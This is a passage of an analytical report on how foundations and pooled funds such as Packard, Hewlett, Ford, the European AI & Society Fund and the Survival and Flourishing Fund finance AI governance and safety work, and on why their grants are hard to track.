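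A more serious weakness is that the coalition's aims are too vague for anyone to judge whether it has met them. In its founding statements, it promises a future in which AI "delivers for humanity" and people have a stake in the technology, but it sets no target for laws, workplace agreements or anything else a reader could check in 2030. Siegel describes the pooled grants as "Building Power, Not Just Commentary", yet several of them pay for research, journalism and public discussion, which can change who has power, but usually slowly and in ways that are hard to trace. The coalition could make its claim testable by stating what a few of the larger grants should achieve. For AI Civics, it might set a target number of towns where people who met in a library go on to change how their local government buys or uses AI.

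## AI grants inside general programmes: Packard, Hewlett and Ford

The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which leading scientists discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The foundation's database entry for the recipient, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists the first grant under "Special Initiatives" and the second under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Neither heading mentions AI, so both are embedded grants.

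The meetings belong more to the catastrophic-risk tradition than to the one based on rights and democracy. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, convened the first one in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. They wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks and inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

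Packard's listed support for the meetings halved from $300,000 to $150,000, with each grant covering 12 months. None of this $450,000 is listed under a programme named for AI. A reader who checked only the democracy programme would find the later $150,000 and might conclude that Packard had just begun to fund the meetings.

### Packard: democracy and a miscellaneous heading

The Packard Foundation has no programme named for AI. Its *Democracy, Rights, and Governance Initiative* (2026) mentions AI under "Building Resilient Futures", one of three areas, where the foundation promises research, policy and safeguards to keep new technology consistent with democratic values. The initiative also helps the federal government work better, partly through new technologies, so a grant from it that involves AI could pay for rules on AI or for software in a benefits office.

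Special Initiatives is an even less helpful heading for someone looking for AI safety money. The Packard Foundation's *Funding Area* page for it lists the foundation's membership fees for philanthropic bodies and the first phase of a park in Salinas, California.

The purpose text is more useful when it is detailed enough. Both entries for the scientists' meetings contain the words "AI Safety", and the 2026 entry adds that the participants work to reduce risks from AI. But several entries on the Packard Foundation's Just Societies list read only "for general support". If one of those grants went to a group that fights police use of face recognition, neither the heading nor the purpose would show it.

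Two other grants also show that the word "AI" doesn't reliably identify governance grants. The Packard Foundation lists $500,000 for networks that will address AI's risks and opportunities for elections and public trust, which is AI governance. It also lists $200,000 for "AI Fluency Training", which gives AI tools and strategies to people who work on democracy and to their funders. The training mostly helps people use AI, though a funder who understands the tools may later make better governance grants. A search for "AI" would find the training grant but miss the governance grant, whose purpose text uses "artificial intelligence" instead.

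Packard has also paid for technical safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* names Packard as a backer of a fund of more than $10 million, alongside the Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An independent administrator, Meridian Prime, runs the fund, so Packard's own list of grants may show Meridian Prime instead of the fund.

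### Hewlett: from cybersecurity to emerging technology

Of the three foundations, only Hewlett now has something close to a declared AI programme, a $100 million initiative of July 2026 that also covers biotechnology and quantum computing. An earlier version of its grants search had filters for programmes such as Education, Performing Arts and U.S. Democracy, and for its old Cyber Initiative, but none for AI.

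Hewlett had been funding AI governance for years by then. It regularly funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* entry for November 2019 records $2 million for CSET's CyberAI programme, which studies how AI affects cybersecurity and competition between countries. Hewlett gave the programme another $3 million in March 2022. It then gave the centre as a whole $300,000 in December 2023 and $275,000 in October 2024. Hewlett filed at least the first three grants under Cyber.

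The four grants total almost $5.6 million. Their one-line purposes contain "AI" only as part of "CyberAI", so a search for "AI" as a separate word would miss all four. Hewlett's longer overviews are much clearer. The 2024 overview describes CSET's work on security and emerging technologies "with a focus on artificial intelligence" and lists subjects from military uses to the future of work.

Hewlett's more recent grants raise a problem of timing, because one of them began more than nine months before the foundation announced the initiative that now covers work of its kind. Vanderbilt University (2026) announced in February that Hewlett would support its research on information warfare with AI. The university's Institute of National Security will build a testbed to observe and measure AI-driven influence campaigns and test ways to counter them. It hopes the results will help policymakers who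 are considering new laws. The grant is worth $2.5 million and runs for two years from 1 October 2025, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Institute of National Security awarded $2.5 million grant* (2026).

Hewlett calls this an exploratory grant and probably made it under Special Projects. Hewlett's *Special Projects* page describes money reserved each year for work outside the foundation's main programmes, including exploring possible new initiatives. Eli Sugarman, who directs Special Projects, is also leading the new technology initiative while it starts up. Unless Hewlett moves the exploratory grants to the new heading, a reader who adds up the initiative's grants in 2031 will miss the $10 million that came first. New grants also take time to appear, because Hewlett's *Grants* database includes them only after staff have reported them to the board and the board has approved them.

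### Ford: one institute under three names

The Ford Foundation files its AI work under the topic Technology. Its *U.S. and International Strategy* treats AI as one of several digital technologies, along with face recognition, that people should design and govern to protect fundamental rights. The database often lists a grant under more than one topic, so AI governance money can also appear under Fair economies or Civil and Human Rights.

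Ford's support for the AI Now Institute shows how hard it can be to follow even one well-known grantee. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for AI Now Institute’s Policy Research Program* records $250,000 in August 2019 but lists New York University as the grantee. *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research* records $170,000 in April 2022 and lists Aspiration, which was apparently acting as a fiscal sponsor. AI Now appears under its own name only in two grants of November 2025. *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* records $367,500, and *General support for AI Now’s research* records $1,015,000, including money to strengthen the institute itself.

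As AI Now became a separate organisation, AI disappeared from the stated purpose of its grants, except in the institute's name. The two older grants were for research on artificial intelligence and its regulation or its effect on rights. The 2025 grants are for research on "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry".

The four grants total $1,802,500. Searching the grant purposes for "artificial intelligence" finds only the two older ones, worth $420,000, or 23% of the total. Searching the grantee names for "AI Now" finds only the other two. Searching both fields for "AI Now" would find all four, but only a reader who already knew about the institute would think to do that. The total covers only Ford's direct grants and excludes the $500,000 that AI Now received from Humanity AI.

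Some of Ford's entries state their subject more clearly. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the AI Policy and Governance Working Group* records $200,000 approved in November 2023 for a group that develops AI policy frameworks. The Ford Foundation's *General support to advance public understanding* is harder to use. It covers support for Data & Society from June 2025 to May 2026, describes the subject as "data-centric technologies and automation", and gives the amount as $0. The entry therefore adds nothing to a total of the grants in the database, though Ford may have recorded the money in another entry.

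The three databases compare as follows. The last row covers only the grants to one recipient at each foundation.

| | Packard | Hewlett | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme named for AI | None | None before July 2026; now one shared with biotechnology and quantum computing | None |
| Where AI governance grants sit | Special Initiatives; Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance | Cyber; probably Special Projects | Technology; Fair economies; Civil and Human Rights |
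| What the purpose text reveals | Clear for the scientists' meetings; only "for general support" for several other grants | Little in the purpose line, much more in the overview | The grantee's subject, sometimes without the word AI |
| What a search for an AI programme would miss | $450,000 for the AI safety dialogues | $5.6M for CSET | $1.8M for AI Now |

### Why the money ends up under other headings

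The most common reason these foundations make AI grants through general programmes is probably that AI affects things they already work on. If a state's software wrongly stops disability payments, the problem concerns poverty, civil rights and AI, and a foundation with a civil rights programme will naturally make the grant through it. In the podcast *Amber Miller, President of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, Miller describes AI as a concern that cuts across Hewlett's work on climate, democracy, education and global development, so an AI grant at such a foundation could come from almost any department.

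Foundations also set their strategies years ahead. Hewlett launched its Cyber Initiative in 2014 as a five-year effort with $4 million a year, according to the foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*. In November 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, the board renewed the initiative at $10 million a year through 2023. When CSET wanted money for AI work in 2019 and 2022, Hewlett's staff had no AI budget, but a project called CyberAI fitted their cybersecurity budget well.

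A foundation may also first fund a new subject from money it keeps for unplanned grants. This would explain why Packard's first grant for the scientists' meetings came from Special Initiatives and the next from a permanent programme.

General support lets a grantee decide how to spend the money. A funder that gives a digital rights group $1 million for general support often doesn't know in advance how much will go to AI, and the group may not know either. It might plan a year of work on data brokers and then spend half the year fighting a bill on police use of AI.

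A foundation will struggle to agree on a database category for this work if its staff disagree about whether the work forms a field. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026), a study that Packard commissioned, draws on interviews with 40 funders, researchers and campaigners. Asked about "the field", some replied, "What field?" One funder admitted that funders have not defined the problem. Another, who had spent many years building up work on technology in the public interest, was sure that a field now exists but that people use different terms for it.

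### How much of a general grant is AI money?

Take a hypothetical foundation that gives $1 million of general support to a digital rights group, which spends 30% of its budget on AI. There are three obvious ways to count the grant:

- **$0**, because the foundation did not give the money for AI.
- **$300,000**, on the assumption that the grant pays for the same mix of work as the rest of the budget.
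- **$1 million**, because the grant keeps an organisation going that works on AI governance.

The choice matters little for one grant, but it can change which funder ranks higher. Suppose Foundation A gives $2 million specifically for AI governance and $10 million in general support to groups like this one, while Foundation B gives $4 million for AI governance and no general support. Foundation A ranks higher only if general support is counted.

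| Share of general support counted | Foundation A | Foundation B | Larger AI funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2M | $4M | B |
| 30% | $5M | $4M | A |
| All | $12M | $4M | A |

Foundation A's total varies sixfold while its actual grants stay the same. Let *s* be the share of general support that counts as AI money. In millions of dollars, A gives more than B if

2 + 10*s* > 4,

which is true when *s* is above 20%. An outsider who estimates that the groups spend 15% of their budgets on AI will rank B first, and one who estimates 25% will rank A first. Few charities publish a figure precise enough to settle such a dispute.

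The proportional method can misstate how much extra AI work the grant made possible, which is the most important question. If the digital rights group had a budget of $4 million before the grant and spent $1 million of it on AI, the extra $1 million would raise its budget to $5 million. If the group used half of the new money for AI, its AI spending would rise to $1.5 million, or 30% of the budget. The proportional method would then credit the foundation with $300,000, even though AI spending rose by $500,000.

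Grants restricted to AI have a similar problem. If Foundation B gives a university centre $1 million for AI policy, the centre may move $400,000 of its unrestricted money from AI to another project. The foundation's records would then correctly show a $1 million AI grant, but the centre's spending on AI would have risen by only $600,000.

Outsiders can rarely see how a grantee would have behaved without a grant, so the best they can do is choose a rule and apply it to every funder. It makes sense to count general support for AI Now in full, even if the grant's purpose text doesn't mention AI, because AI is the institute's main subject. For a digital rights group that works on many subjects, a range from zero to the full grant is more honest than a single figure. If the group publishes its spending on AI, a proportional estimate can be given within that range.

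Grants that cover several technologies need the same treatment. The Hoover Institution is using Hewlett money for a Tech Futures Lab that will examine technology risks in general. The lab's work complements a Stanford review that covers AI among many other emerging technologies. A tracker will overstate Hewlett's AI giving if it counts the whole grant and understate it if it leaves the grant out.

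### Should AI have its own programme?

The main argument for funding AI work through general programmes is expertise. A civil rights lawyer who has spent ten years on lending discrimination knows the law, the regulators and the banks' usual defences, and can apply that knowledge to a lending algorithm. Shevin and colleagues argue that an AI system used in health care, lending or employment should meet the legal and professional requirements of that field, though one of their interviewees doubted there was consensus on this. If that is the goal, existing health and employment programmes are a reasonable place to fund the work. One funder complained that technology is cut off from people who work on democracy, and wanted funders to integrate it into other areas.

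Embedding AI grants in general programmes can also bring in grantmakers who would otherwise stay away. One philanthropic leader told the researchers that many colleagues avoid the subject because they don't feel like technology experts, and that a good grantmaker in this area doesn't need to know how neural networks work. A labour programme officer may be more willing to fund a union's campaign on workplace surveillance if the grant stays in the labour programme.

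One expert also gave a political reason, which was that opportunities to make AI policy directly were closing and it was better to build AI governance into a broader platform for economic justice. This may be a good tactic in a hostile legislature, but it makes the funding harder for the public to follow, because the money goes to campaigns that do not present themselves as being about AI.

These interviews are evidence of what funders believe, not of whether embedded grants achieve more. All three authors have worked for foundations that embed their AI grants, two currently at Packard and one formerly at Ford. They acknowledge that most of the people they chose to interview worked on existing harms. Fewer than a tenth prioritised runaway or superintelligent systems.

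That small share points to the main weakness of embedding. Staff in a democracy programme will tend to notice the AI problems that resemble their usual concerns, such as faked videos before an election. There may be nobody assigned to consider what happens if AI systems become better than people at most work, or if a laboratory loses control of one. One participant urged funders in other fields to hold a meeting where their grantees could think through such a future with people who expect it. Packard's support for the scientists' meetings shows that a democracy programme can pay for work on extreme risks, but $150,000 is a small commitment. A foundation with a separate AI programme would have staff who had to consider those risks every year.

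A declared programme also makes it easier for applicants to tell whether their work fits. The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* programme doesn't have AI in its title, but the first line of its description is about "the governance of artificial intelligence", and the page mentions evaluation, auditing and accountability. An applicant with an idea for auditing hiring software can see that it fits. At Packard, the same applicant would have to guess that it belongs under a heading about resilient futures for democracy. Unclear headings mostly hurt newcomers, because organisations with good connections can ask a programme officer.

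An embedded grant also depends on the programme around it. While Hewlett's Cyber Initiative had money, CSET's CyberAI programme received the equivalent of $1 million a year. The second CyberAI grant ended in March 2025, and the two smaller grants that overlapped with it together provided about $425,000 a year. Hewlett may have had other reasons for giving less, and it may have made further grants since. Still, when a foundation winds up a cybersecurity programme, the AI work it funds is likely to shrink too, even if interest in AI is rising. A separately named programme offers only limited protection, as Hewlett's new initiative is due to run only until 2031.

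Separate budgets can also distort how grantees present their work. If a foundation has $20 million for AI and a shrinking budget for privacy, a privacy group has a strong reason to rewrite its proposal around AI. Some of the growth in declared AI funding would then go to existing work under a new name.

A foundation could get most of the benefits of both approaches by leaving each grant in its present programme and adding an AI label in its database. Ford could already do this, because its database can attach several topics to one grant. Adding the topic totals together would double-count some grants, such as the $170,000 grant to AI Now through Aspiration, which is listed under both Fair economies and Technology. For general support, the label could include the grantee's own estimate of how much of its work concerns AI, since the grantee can make that estimate in a few minutes and an outsider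 may not be able to make it at all.

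## The European AI and Society Fund: pooled money for digital rights

The European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund for AI governance, started in 2020, five years before Humanity AI. It gives foundations' money to campaigners, lawyers and journalists who try to influence how governments regulate and use AI. The fund lists its grants with their amounts, and for 2022 and 2023 it also published each foundation's contribution. But because the money is pooled, nobody can trace a grant to a particular foundation.

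### How the pool works

Ten foundations backed the fund in its first year, according to the European AI Fund's *Annual Report August 2020* (2021), published under the fund's original name. They included Ford and Mozilla from the United States, Stiftung Mercator and the Robert Bosch Foundation from Germany, Luminate, and the Open Society Foundations, created by the investor George Soros. At the launch, the co-chairs complained that civil society's voice "often gets lost" in the debate over AI rules, as idw's *New European AI Fund to shape the direction of AI in Europe* (2020) reported. They wanted consumer groups, racial justice organisations and trade unions to have their own AI experts.

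The Network of European Foundations, an association in Brussels, hosts the fund. Every partner foundation sits on the fund's Steering Committee, which elects two co-chairs, guides the strategy and approves grants, so the foundations still choose the grantees jointly.

The first open call drew 220 short applications from 28 countries. The fund's director and a donor representative screened them, and a committee of donors invited 32 groups to write full applications. Five outside experts then reviewed these, and 16 groups received grants. The fund raised the budget from €1 million to €1.55 million during the process. It concluded that the experts should have joined earlier and attended the selection meeting. For a smaller round on technology in the Covid-19 pandemic, the fund invited organisations to apply instead of holding an open call, and it funded six.

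In later open calls, between 4% and 10% of applicants succeeded.

| Round | Applicants | Grants | Success rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First open call, 2020–21 | 220 | 16 | 7% | €1.55M |
| Second open call, 2022 | 143 | 14 | 10% | €1.9M |
| Small grants, 2023 | 159 | 7 | 4% | €0.2M |
| AI accountability, 2025 | 325 | 15 | 5% | €2M |
| Renewals for 2026–27 | 24 existing grantees | 14 | 58% | €1.8M |

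The fund planned three rounds of small grants but spent the whole budget in the first. If each of the 159 applicants had worked on its proposal for two days, they would have used 318 working days, more than a year of one person's time, to compete for €200,000. Open calls give unknown groups a chance, but at these success rates they also take a lot of the sector's time.

### What each foundation paid

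Readers can calculate the foundations' shares from the financial pages of two European AI & Society Fund annual reports. The table takes income received in 2022 from *Annual Report December 2021* (2023) and budgeted income for 2023 from *Annual report 2023* (2024).

| Foundation | 2022 | 2023 | Share of both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Society Foundations | €595,000 | €415,000 | 22.5% |
| Oak | €200,000 | €240,000 | 9.8% |
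| Nicolas Puech, apparently renamed Isocrates | €200,000 | €200,000 | 8.9% |
| King Baudouin | €175,000 | €175,000 | 7.8% |
| Robert Bosch | €150,000 | €165,000 | 7.0% |
| MacArthur | – | €278,000 | 6.2% |
| Limelight | €250,000 | – | 5.6% |
| Stiftung Mercator | €250,000 | – | 5.6% |
| Mozilla | €233,000 | – | 5.2% |
| Luminate | €227,000 | – | 5.1% |
| Ford | €111,000 | €114,000 | 5.0% |
| Charles Stewart Mott | €44,000 | €113,000 | 3.5% |
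| Adessium | – | €150,000 | 3.3% |
| Porticus | €150,000 | – | 3.3% |
| Bertelsmann | €50,000 | – | 1.1% |
| **All** | **€2.63M** | **€1.85M** | |

The pool depended much less on one donor than the catastrophic-risk field does on Coefficient Giving. The pool's largest contributor supplied less than a quarter of the money.

A single year's list of contributions can omit current partners, because some foundations pay for several years at once. Five of the fund's 13 partners at the end of 2023 are missing from that year's list. The fund says its partners contributed over €2 million in 2023, so it may have received more than it budgeted.

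Part of the pooled money pays for running the fund. In 2023 the fund spent €2.35 million, of which 79% went on grants and extra support for grantees, 7% on events, research and communications, and 14% on staff, coordination and the host. In return, a foundation without an AI specialist gets access to a team that knows the field. The fund had budgeted €2.59 million for grants that year but paid only €1.80 million, because grantees were slow to ask for their instalments. It carried the rest over to 2024.

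### The 2021 mapping

In its second year, the fund commissioned a study of the field, *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* (European AI Fund, 2021). One part, by the consultant Julia Reinhardt, covers other funders. In June and July 2021, she interviewed four US funders and ten European foundations outside the pool. Three of the ten were foundations only in the legal sense and usually sought grants themselves.

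None of the ten had a programme with AI in its title. They funded the work under headings such as "Public Interest", "Human Rights" and "Digitisation and Society", so European AI grants were also embedded in broader programmes. Typical budgets for this kind of work were €1 million to €3 million a year, often spread over many grantees, compared with $3 million to $14 million at the American foundations. These ranges come from a handful of interviews and cover technology policy in general, so they can't be used to estimate Europe's total spending on AI governance.

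In another part of the study, academics and civil society groups most often named investigations and lawsuits as the field's greatest needs. The fund followed this advice in 2022, when its second open call brought in groups that audit algorithms, go to court or do investigative journalism.

### The 2023 review

The European AI & Society Fund's *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) returned to the question two years later, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. It had three sources of evidence:

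- a voluntary, confidential survey of the fund's own grantees, who reported their finances in February 2023
- desk research on 32 foundations
- interviews by Reinhardt with 11 European foundations outside the fund, plus one with a programme manager at MacArthur

The fund promised grantees that it would not share their survey answers, even with its partner foundations, because grantees feared that talking openly about money would hurt their chances of getting more. It also let them answer in any format, which made the survey easier to complete but the reported sums hard to compare.

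The grantees named 41 philanthropic funders, but two thirds of the grantees received money from at least one of the fund's partners in addition to their grant from the pool. They relied especially on Open Society, Bosch and Luminate for core funding, which pays for salaries and rent rather than a particular project. Several worried about strategy discussions then under way at some of these foundations. Many expected to cut back or stop their AI work if nobody replaced the fund's grant when it ended.

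Money was also unevenly spread across the continent. German groups were much better funded than those working in Spain and Poland, where few foundations were active and groups publishing in the local language struggled to become known abroad. One European Union programme had a €16 million call that included digital rights, but the paperwork deterred some grantees from applying. Only one grantee reported taking corporate donations.

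The foundations outside the pool gave several reasons for staying out of AI. Many thought it too technical for their staff and trustees. One trustee had paid for two conferences on the subject, but the foundation was unlikely to go further because nobody on its team knew enough. Others feared that funding AI work would take money from existing priorities. A programme manager at a foundation for young migrants saw AI-driven disinformation as part of its remit, but the leadership worried about diluting its work. The war in Ukraine, the climate emergency and inflation were also putting pressure on the same budgets. Some foundations were interested in AI but not in pooling money, and preferred to start with information and meetings, without commitment.

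Where a foundation had moved into the field, one determined trustee or programme manager had usually pushed for it. The fund took this as a reason to support such people. It also means a foundation's interest may disappear when that person changes jobs.

The review probably overstates foundations' interest. Many foundations whose work was only loosely connected to technology did not reply to the fund's approaches, and they may well have had the strongest reasons for staying out. The fund was also interviewing potential members. Limelight and Adessium, both interviewed in 2021, soon joined, as did MacArthur. Fondation de France, interviewed for the 2023 review, was part of the fund's community by the time of its *Our impact in 2024*.

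Four European foundations took part in both rounds of interviews, and little had changed between them. Few programmes had AI in their names, and foundations still usually came to AI through work on democracy and human rights. The 2021 study predicted that American funding against racial bias in AI would keep growing, but the MacArthur interviewee said two years later that it was receding. The fund warned that philanthropy's interest in AI might have a limit and that it might then have to rethink its approach.

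### Growth up to 2026

The fund kept growing, from 13 partners at the end of 2023 to 17 a year later, when it reported €3.5 million of new grants to 45 organisations and 14 research fellows. In 2025 it supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that by 2026 the fund had 18 partners and had raised €10 million in 18 months, or about €6.7 million a year. In 2022 the fund had hoped for €2.675 million a year and 14 partners by 2025, so it comfortably beat its target. The headline uses the word "pledge" while the text uses "brought in", so it is unclear how much of the money the fund has received.

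The €10 million almost certainly overlaps with the "more than €5 million" that the European AI & Society Fund said it secured in 2024, so the two figures should not be added together. The fund's announcement of the earlier sum described it as more than half of a €10 million fundraising goal.

Even after this growth, the fund is small, with €10 million, roughly the size of Coefficient Giving's single grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. The fund's latest programme, *Building Narrative Power*, offers €2 million in grants of up to €150,000 for work on how people talk about data centres, jobs and young people's lives.

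### From the pool to Spain's Supreme Court

Fundación Ciudadana Civio, a nonprofit newsroom in Spain, was one of the grant-seeking foundations that Reinhardt interviewed in 2021. In November 2022 the fund gave it a two-year grant of €60,000. Civio was already suing the Spanish government for the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who is eligible for certain social benefits. Without the code, outsiders could not check whether the program applied the law correctly.

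In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to release the code, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Hidden automated decisions for social services*. The case had taken seven years, so it began about two years before the European AI & Society Fund existed and four years before Civio's first grant from it. When the fund's money came, Civio still had to take the case to the Supreme Court. David Cabo, Civio's director, says on the fund's *About Us* page that the support helped Civio "pursue the BOSCO case all the way to a Supreme Court victory". Praise from a grantee on its funder's website is weak evidence of how much the grant mattered, though the dates fit his claim.

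The grant also paid for journalism and coalition-building, so the lawsuit's share of the €60,000 is unclear. Still, there are probably few cheaper ways to help establish a national precedent on public algorithms. Civio received another €77,000 for 2026 and 2027, partly to use the ruling in new cases. It also has €25,000 from the Digital Freedom Fund, a separate organisation, to document where public bodies fail to comply with the ruling and what arguments they use.

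The fund's part in the EU's AI Act is much harder to isolate. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights (EDRi), three digital rights groups with grants of €243,000 to €293,000 each, lobbied on the law together for years. A joint statement in 2021 had 123 signatories. Late in the negotiations, the fund gave the Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office another €40,000 to reach national governments, which led to a meeting hosted by Spain's EU presidency.

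The political agreement of December 2023 required some users of AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights. It also at least partly banned social scoring, remote biometric recognition and predictive policing. These measures were among the campaigners' demands, though they had wanted stricter bans. EDRi says these gains would not have happened without the coalition, but members of the European Parliament, regulators and governments had their own reasons to want safeguards. The campaigners had far less money than their opponents. The fund estimates that industry spends €113 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, more than 60 times what the fund itself paid in grants in 2023.

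Some grants took much longer to have any effect. The European Network Against Racism had a grant from April 2021, but trouble recruiting delayed the start of the work until September 2022.

### When a large funder leaves

The grantees were right to worry about strategy changes. In the summer of 2023, the Open Society Foundations announced it would cut at least 40% of its staff, and then told grantees it would end large parts of its work in the European Union. Two smaller partners left the pool that year. Bertelsmann changed its strategy, and Isocrates stopped making new grants.

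Open Society was still a partner in the pool when the fund published its 2023 report in March 2024, and one of its staff was still co-chair. Its budgeted contribution for 2023 was 30% lower than the year before, but that may simply reflect the payment schedule.

The pool could replace Open Society's contribution fairly easily. Open Society gave about €1 million over 2022 and 2023, and the Postcode Loterij, a Dutch lottery foundation, has since promised the same amount. The greater danger was that the groups supported by the pool would lose the core grants Open Society made to them directly. If a group with an annual budget of €600,000 received €200,000 a year from Open Society and €60,000 from the pool, losing the direct grant would cost it a third of its budget, and the pool would have to more than quadruple its own grant to make up the difference.

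The fund's grants are too small to support a whole organisation. The 14 renewals for 2026 and 2027 average about €131,000, or €65,000 a year, which pays for roughly one specialist. For example, the fund pays for a full-time AI policy officer at the European Disability Forum. This gives the forum expertise it did not have before, but it still needs other funders to pay for the rest of the organisation.

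The fund has also had to drop groups. In 2024 it extended support for 21 organisations until December 2025, according to its *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society*. It then assessed 24 grantees for the next two years of funding and ended support for ten, according to its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*.

As European funders left, American foundations became more important. The fund described MacArthur's membership as one of that foundation's first ventures into funding in Europe. Hewlett has also joined, and Eli Sugarman says membership helps it include Europe in its AI grantmaking. Having both as members makes the pool less vulnerable to European funders' decisions, but exposes it more to changes of strategy at the American foundations.

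### How visible is the money?

The European AI & Society Fund is a declared programme with a good grant list. Its *Grantee Database* lists the amount, date, length and purpose of each grant. The 14 renewals add up to €1.83 million, which rounds to the announced €1.8 million, so the itemised share of that round is 100%.

The European AI & Society Fund's overall totals are less reliable. On an earlier version of its *About Us* page, the fund reported distributing over €14.5 million since 2020, but the current page lists €13.6 million awarded. A running total should not fall, so the older figure may have included training and events, or the fund may have corrected a mistake. Adding up the individual grants is a safer way to get a total.

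Individual contributions are harder to trace because the announcement of the €10 million does not show how much each of the 18 partners gave. The fund has announced some gifts separately, including €1 million from the Postcode Loterij and $1 million from Luminate, which together would be about a fifth of the total. The best source for the rest is the financial section of each annual report, where the fund listed contributions for 2022 and 2023.

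Readers can partly check the contributions from Ford, MacArthur, Mott and Hewlett against tax returns, because these four are US private foundations. The returns may list the Network of European Foundations instead of the fund, and the amounts will not match exactly. MacArthur's contribution of €277,906.44, for example, was probably a round sum in dollars before conversion.

Even with perfect records, no one could trace a foundation's money to a particular grantee. Assigning Open Society 22.5% of Civio's first grant, or €13,500, assumes that every foundation's money was spread evenly over every grant. The pool also carried almost €2 million into 2022 from earlier years, when the shares may have been different. Crediting every partner with the full €60,000 would be worse, because one small grant would then appear as more than €700,000 of funding.

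Some grantees pass part of the money on to other groups. EDRi has used part of its grant to support members and partners working on the AI Act, and the European Disability Forum started its own small grants because its members had no money for AI work. A payment from Ford could appear in Ford's tax return, the fund's database and a grantee's accounts before it reaches the group that does the work.

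Pooling means that a grant can't be traced to a particular donor, but this matters less here than in a donor-advised fund because the partners are named and jointly approve the grants. A reader who objects to a grant therefore knows which institutions are responsible. Sharing responsibility can also make it easier to fund unpopular causes, such as the digital rights of sex workers or undocumented migrants, that a cautious foundation might not support alone. But it lets a foundation take credit for the pool's successes without revealing whether it argued for or against a grant. The fund could be more transparent by publishing which foundations took part in each selection and, next to every fundraising total, how much each partner has promised and paid.

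## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the donor advisers

The foundations behind the European fund choose their grants in a committee. Rich individuals who want to fund AI safety often have no committee or programme staff, so they rely on others' judgement. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, does this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which publishes a list of recommended grants with the amounts. The adviser Longview Philanthropy gives its clients recommendations in private, and outsiders have had to piece together its totals from forum posts and job advertisements.

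### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, runs it. Since 2019 the fund has organised about $216 million of giving, according to Manifund.

Applicants fill in one form, which automatically requests a speculation grant, an advance that usually arrives within a month of approval. About 40 "speculators" approve these advances from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each. An advance guarantees the applicant a place in the next full round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's application instructions, over 95% of evaluated applications had received one. Speculators therefore largely decide who is considered for the larger grants, but they can stay anonymous, and the published list doesn't show whom they turned away.

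Part-time evaluators called recommenders then assess the remaining applications. Twelve served in 2026, six on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track about concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track about people with little power. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a recommender four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had over 200 applications and that each recommender is expected to work about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if divided evenly. In practice, recommenders skim every application and study a selection, and Mowshowitz has sometimes worked several times the expected hours.

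For each project they study, recommenders estimate how much good the next dollar would do, given what the project already has. The first $100,000 might keep a small group running, while the fifth $100,000 might only let it hire slightly sooner. Recommenders debate and revise these estimates. Tallinn similarly sets how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar.

Software turns the recommenders' estimates into grants. The algorithm goes through the recommenders in turn, moving money for each one to the project where that person thinks it would do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The funder can then adjust the amounts.

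In a hypothetical round, two recommenders, Anna and Ben, each have $200,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The numbers are the value each recommender puts on a project's next $100,000.

| Next $100,000 for | Anna | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing lab, first | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Testing lab, second | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Testing lab, third | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Legal clinic, first | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Legal clinic, second | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

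Anna goes first and gives the lab $100,000. Ben now values giving the lab another $100,000 at 4 and giving the clinic its first $100,000 at 7, so he funds the clinic. Anna then gives the lab its second $100,000, and Ben does the same for the clinic. Each project ends up with $200,000, although Anna thinks the clinic is worthless, because she can't veto Ben's choices.

If the same $400,000 were divided according to the average column, the lab would get $300,000 and the clinic $100,000. SFF also uses some averaging, through a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that gives every recommender equal weight. Compared with taking turns, averaging favors projects that many people like over those that one person loves. The result also depends on how much money the funder trusts each recommender to direct. If Tallinn let Anna direct $300,000 and Ben $100,000, the lab would again get $300,000.

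The example also shows how someone could game the process. If Ben went first and answered honestly, he would pay for the lab's first $100,000, and the clinic would get only $100,000. By pretending to value the lab at 6 instead of 8, he could leave Anna to pay for the lab and get the clinic its full $200,000. Smaller steps make the order of turns matter less, but Ben would still gain by hiding his enthusiasm for projects that others will fund anyway. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system somewhat, though he thinks others would notice.

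### The 2026 main round

SFF recommended $63.13 million in its 2026 main round, across 115 grants to 114 organisations. Tallinn funds $34.10 million of this, and Dustin Moskovitz funds the other $29.03 million. SFF had estimated a total of $14 million to $28 million.

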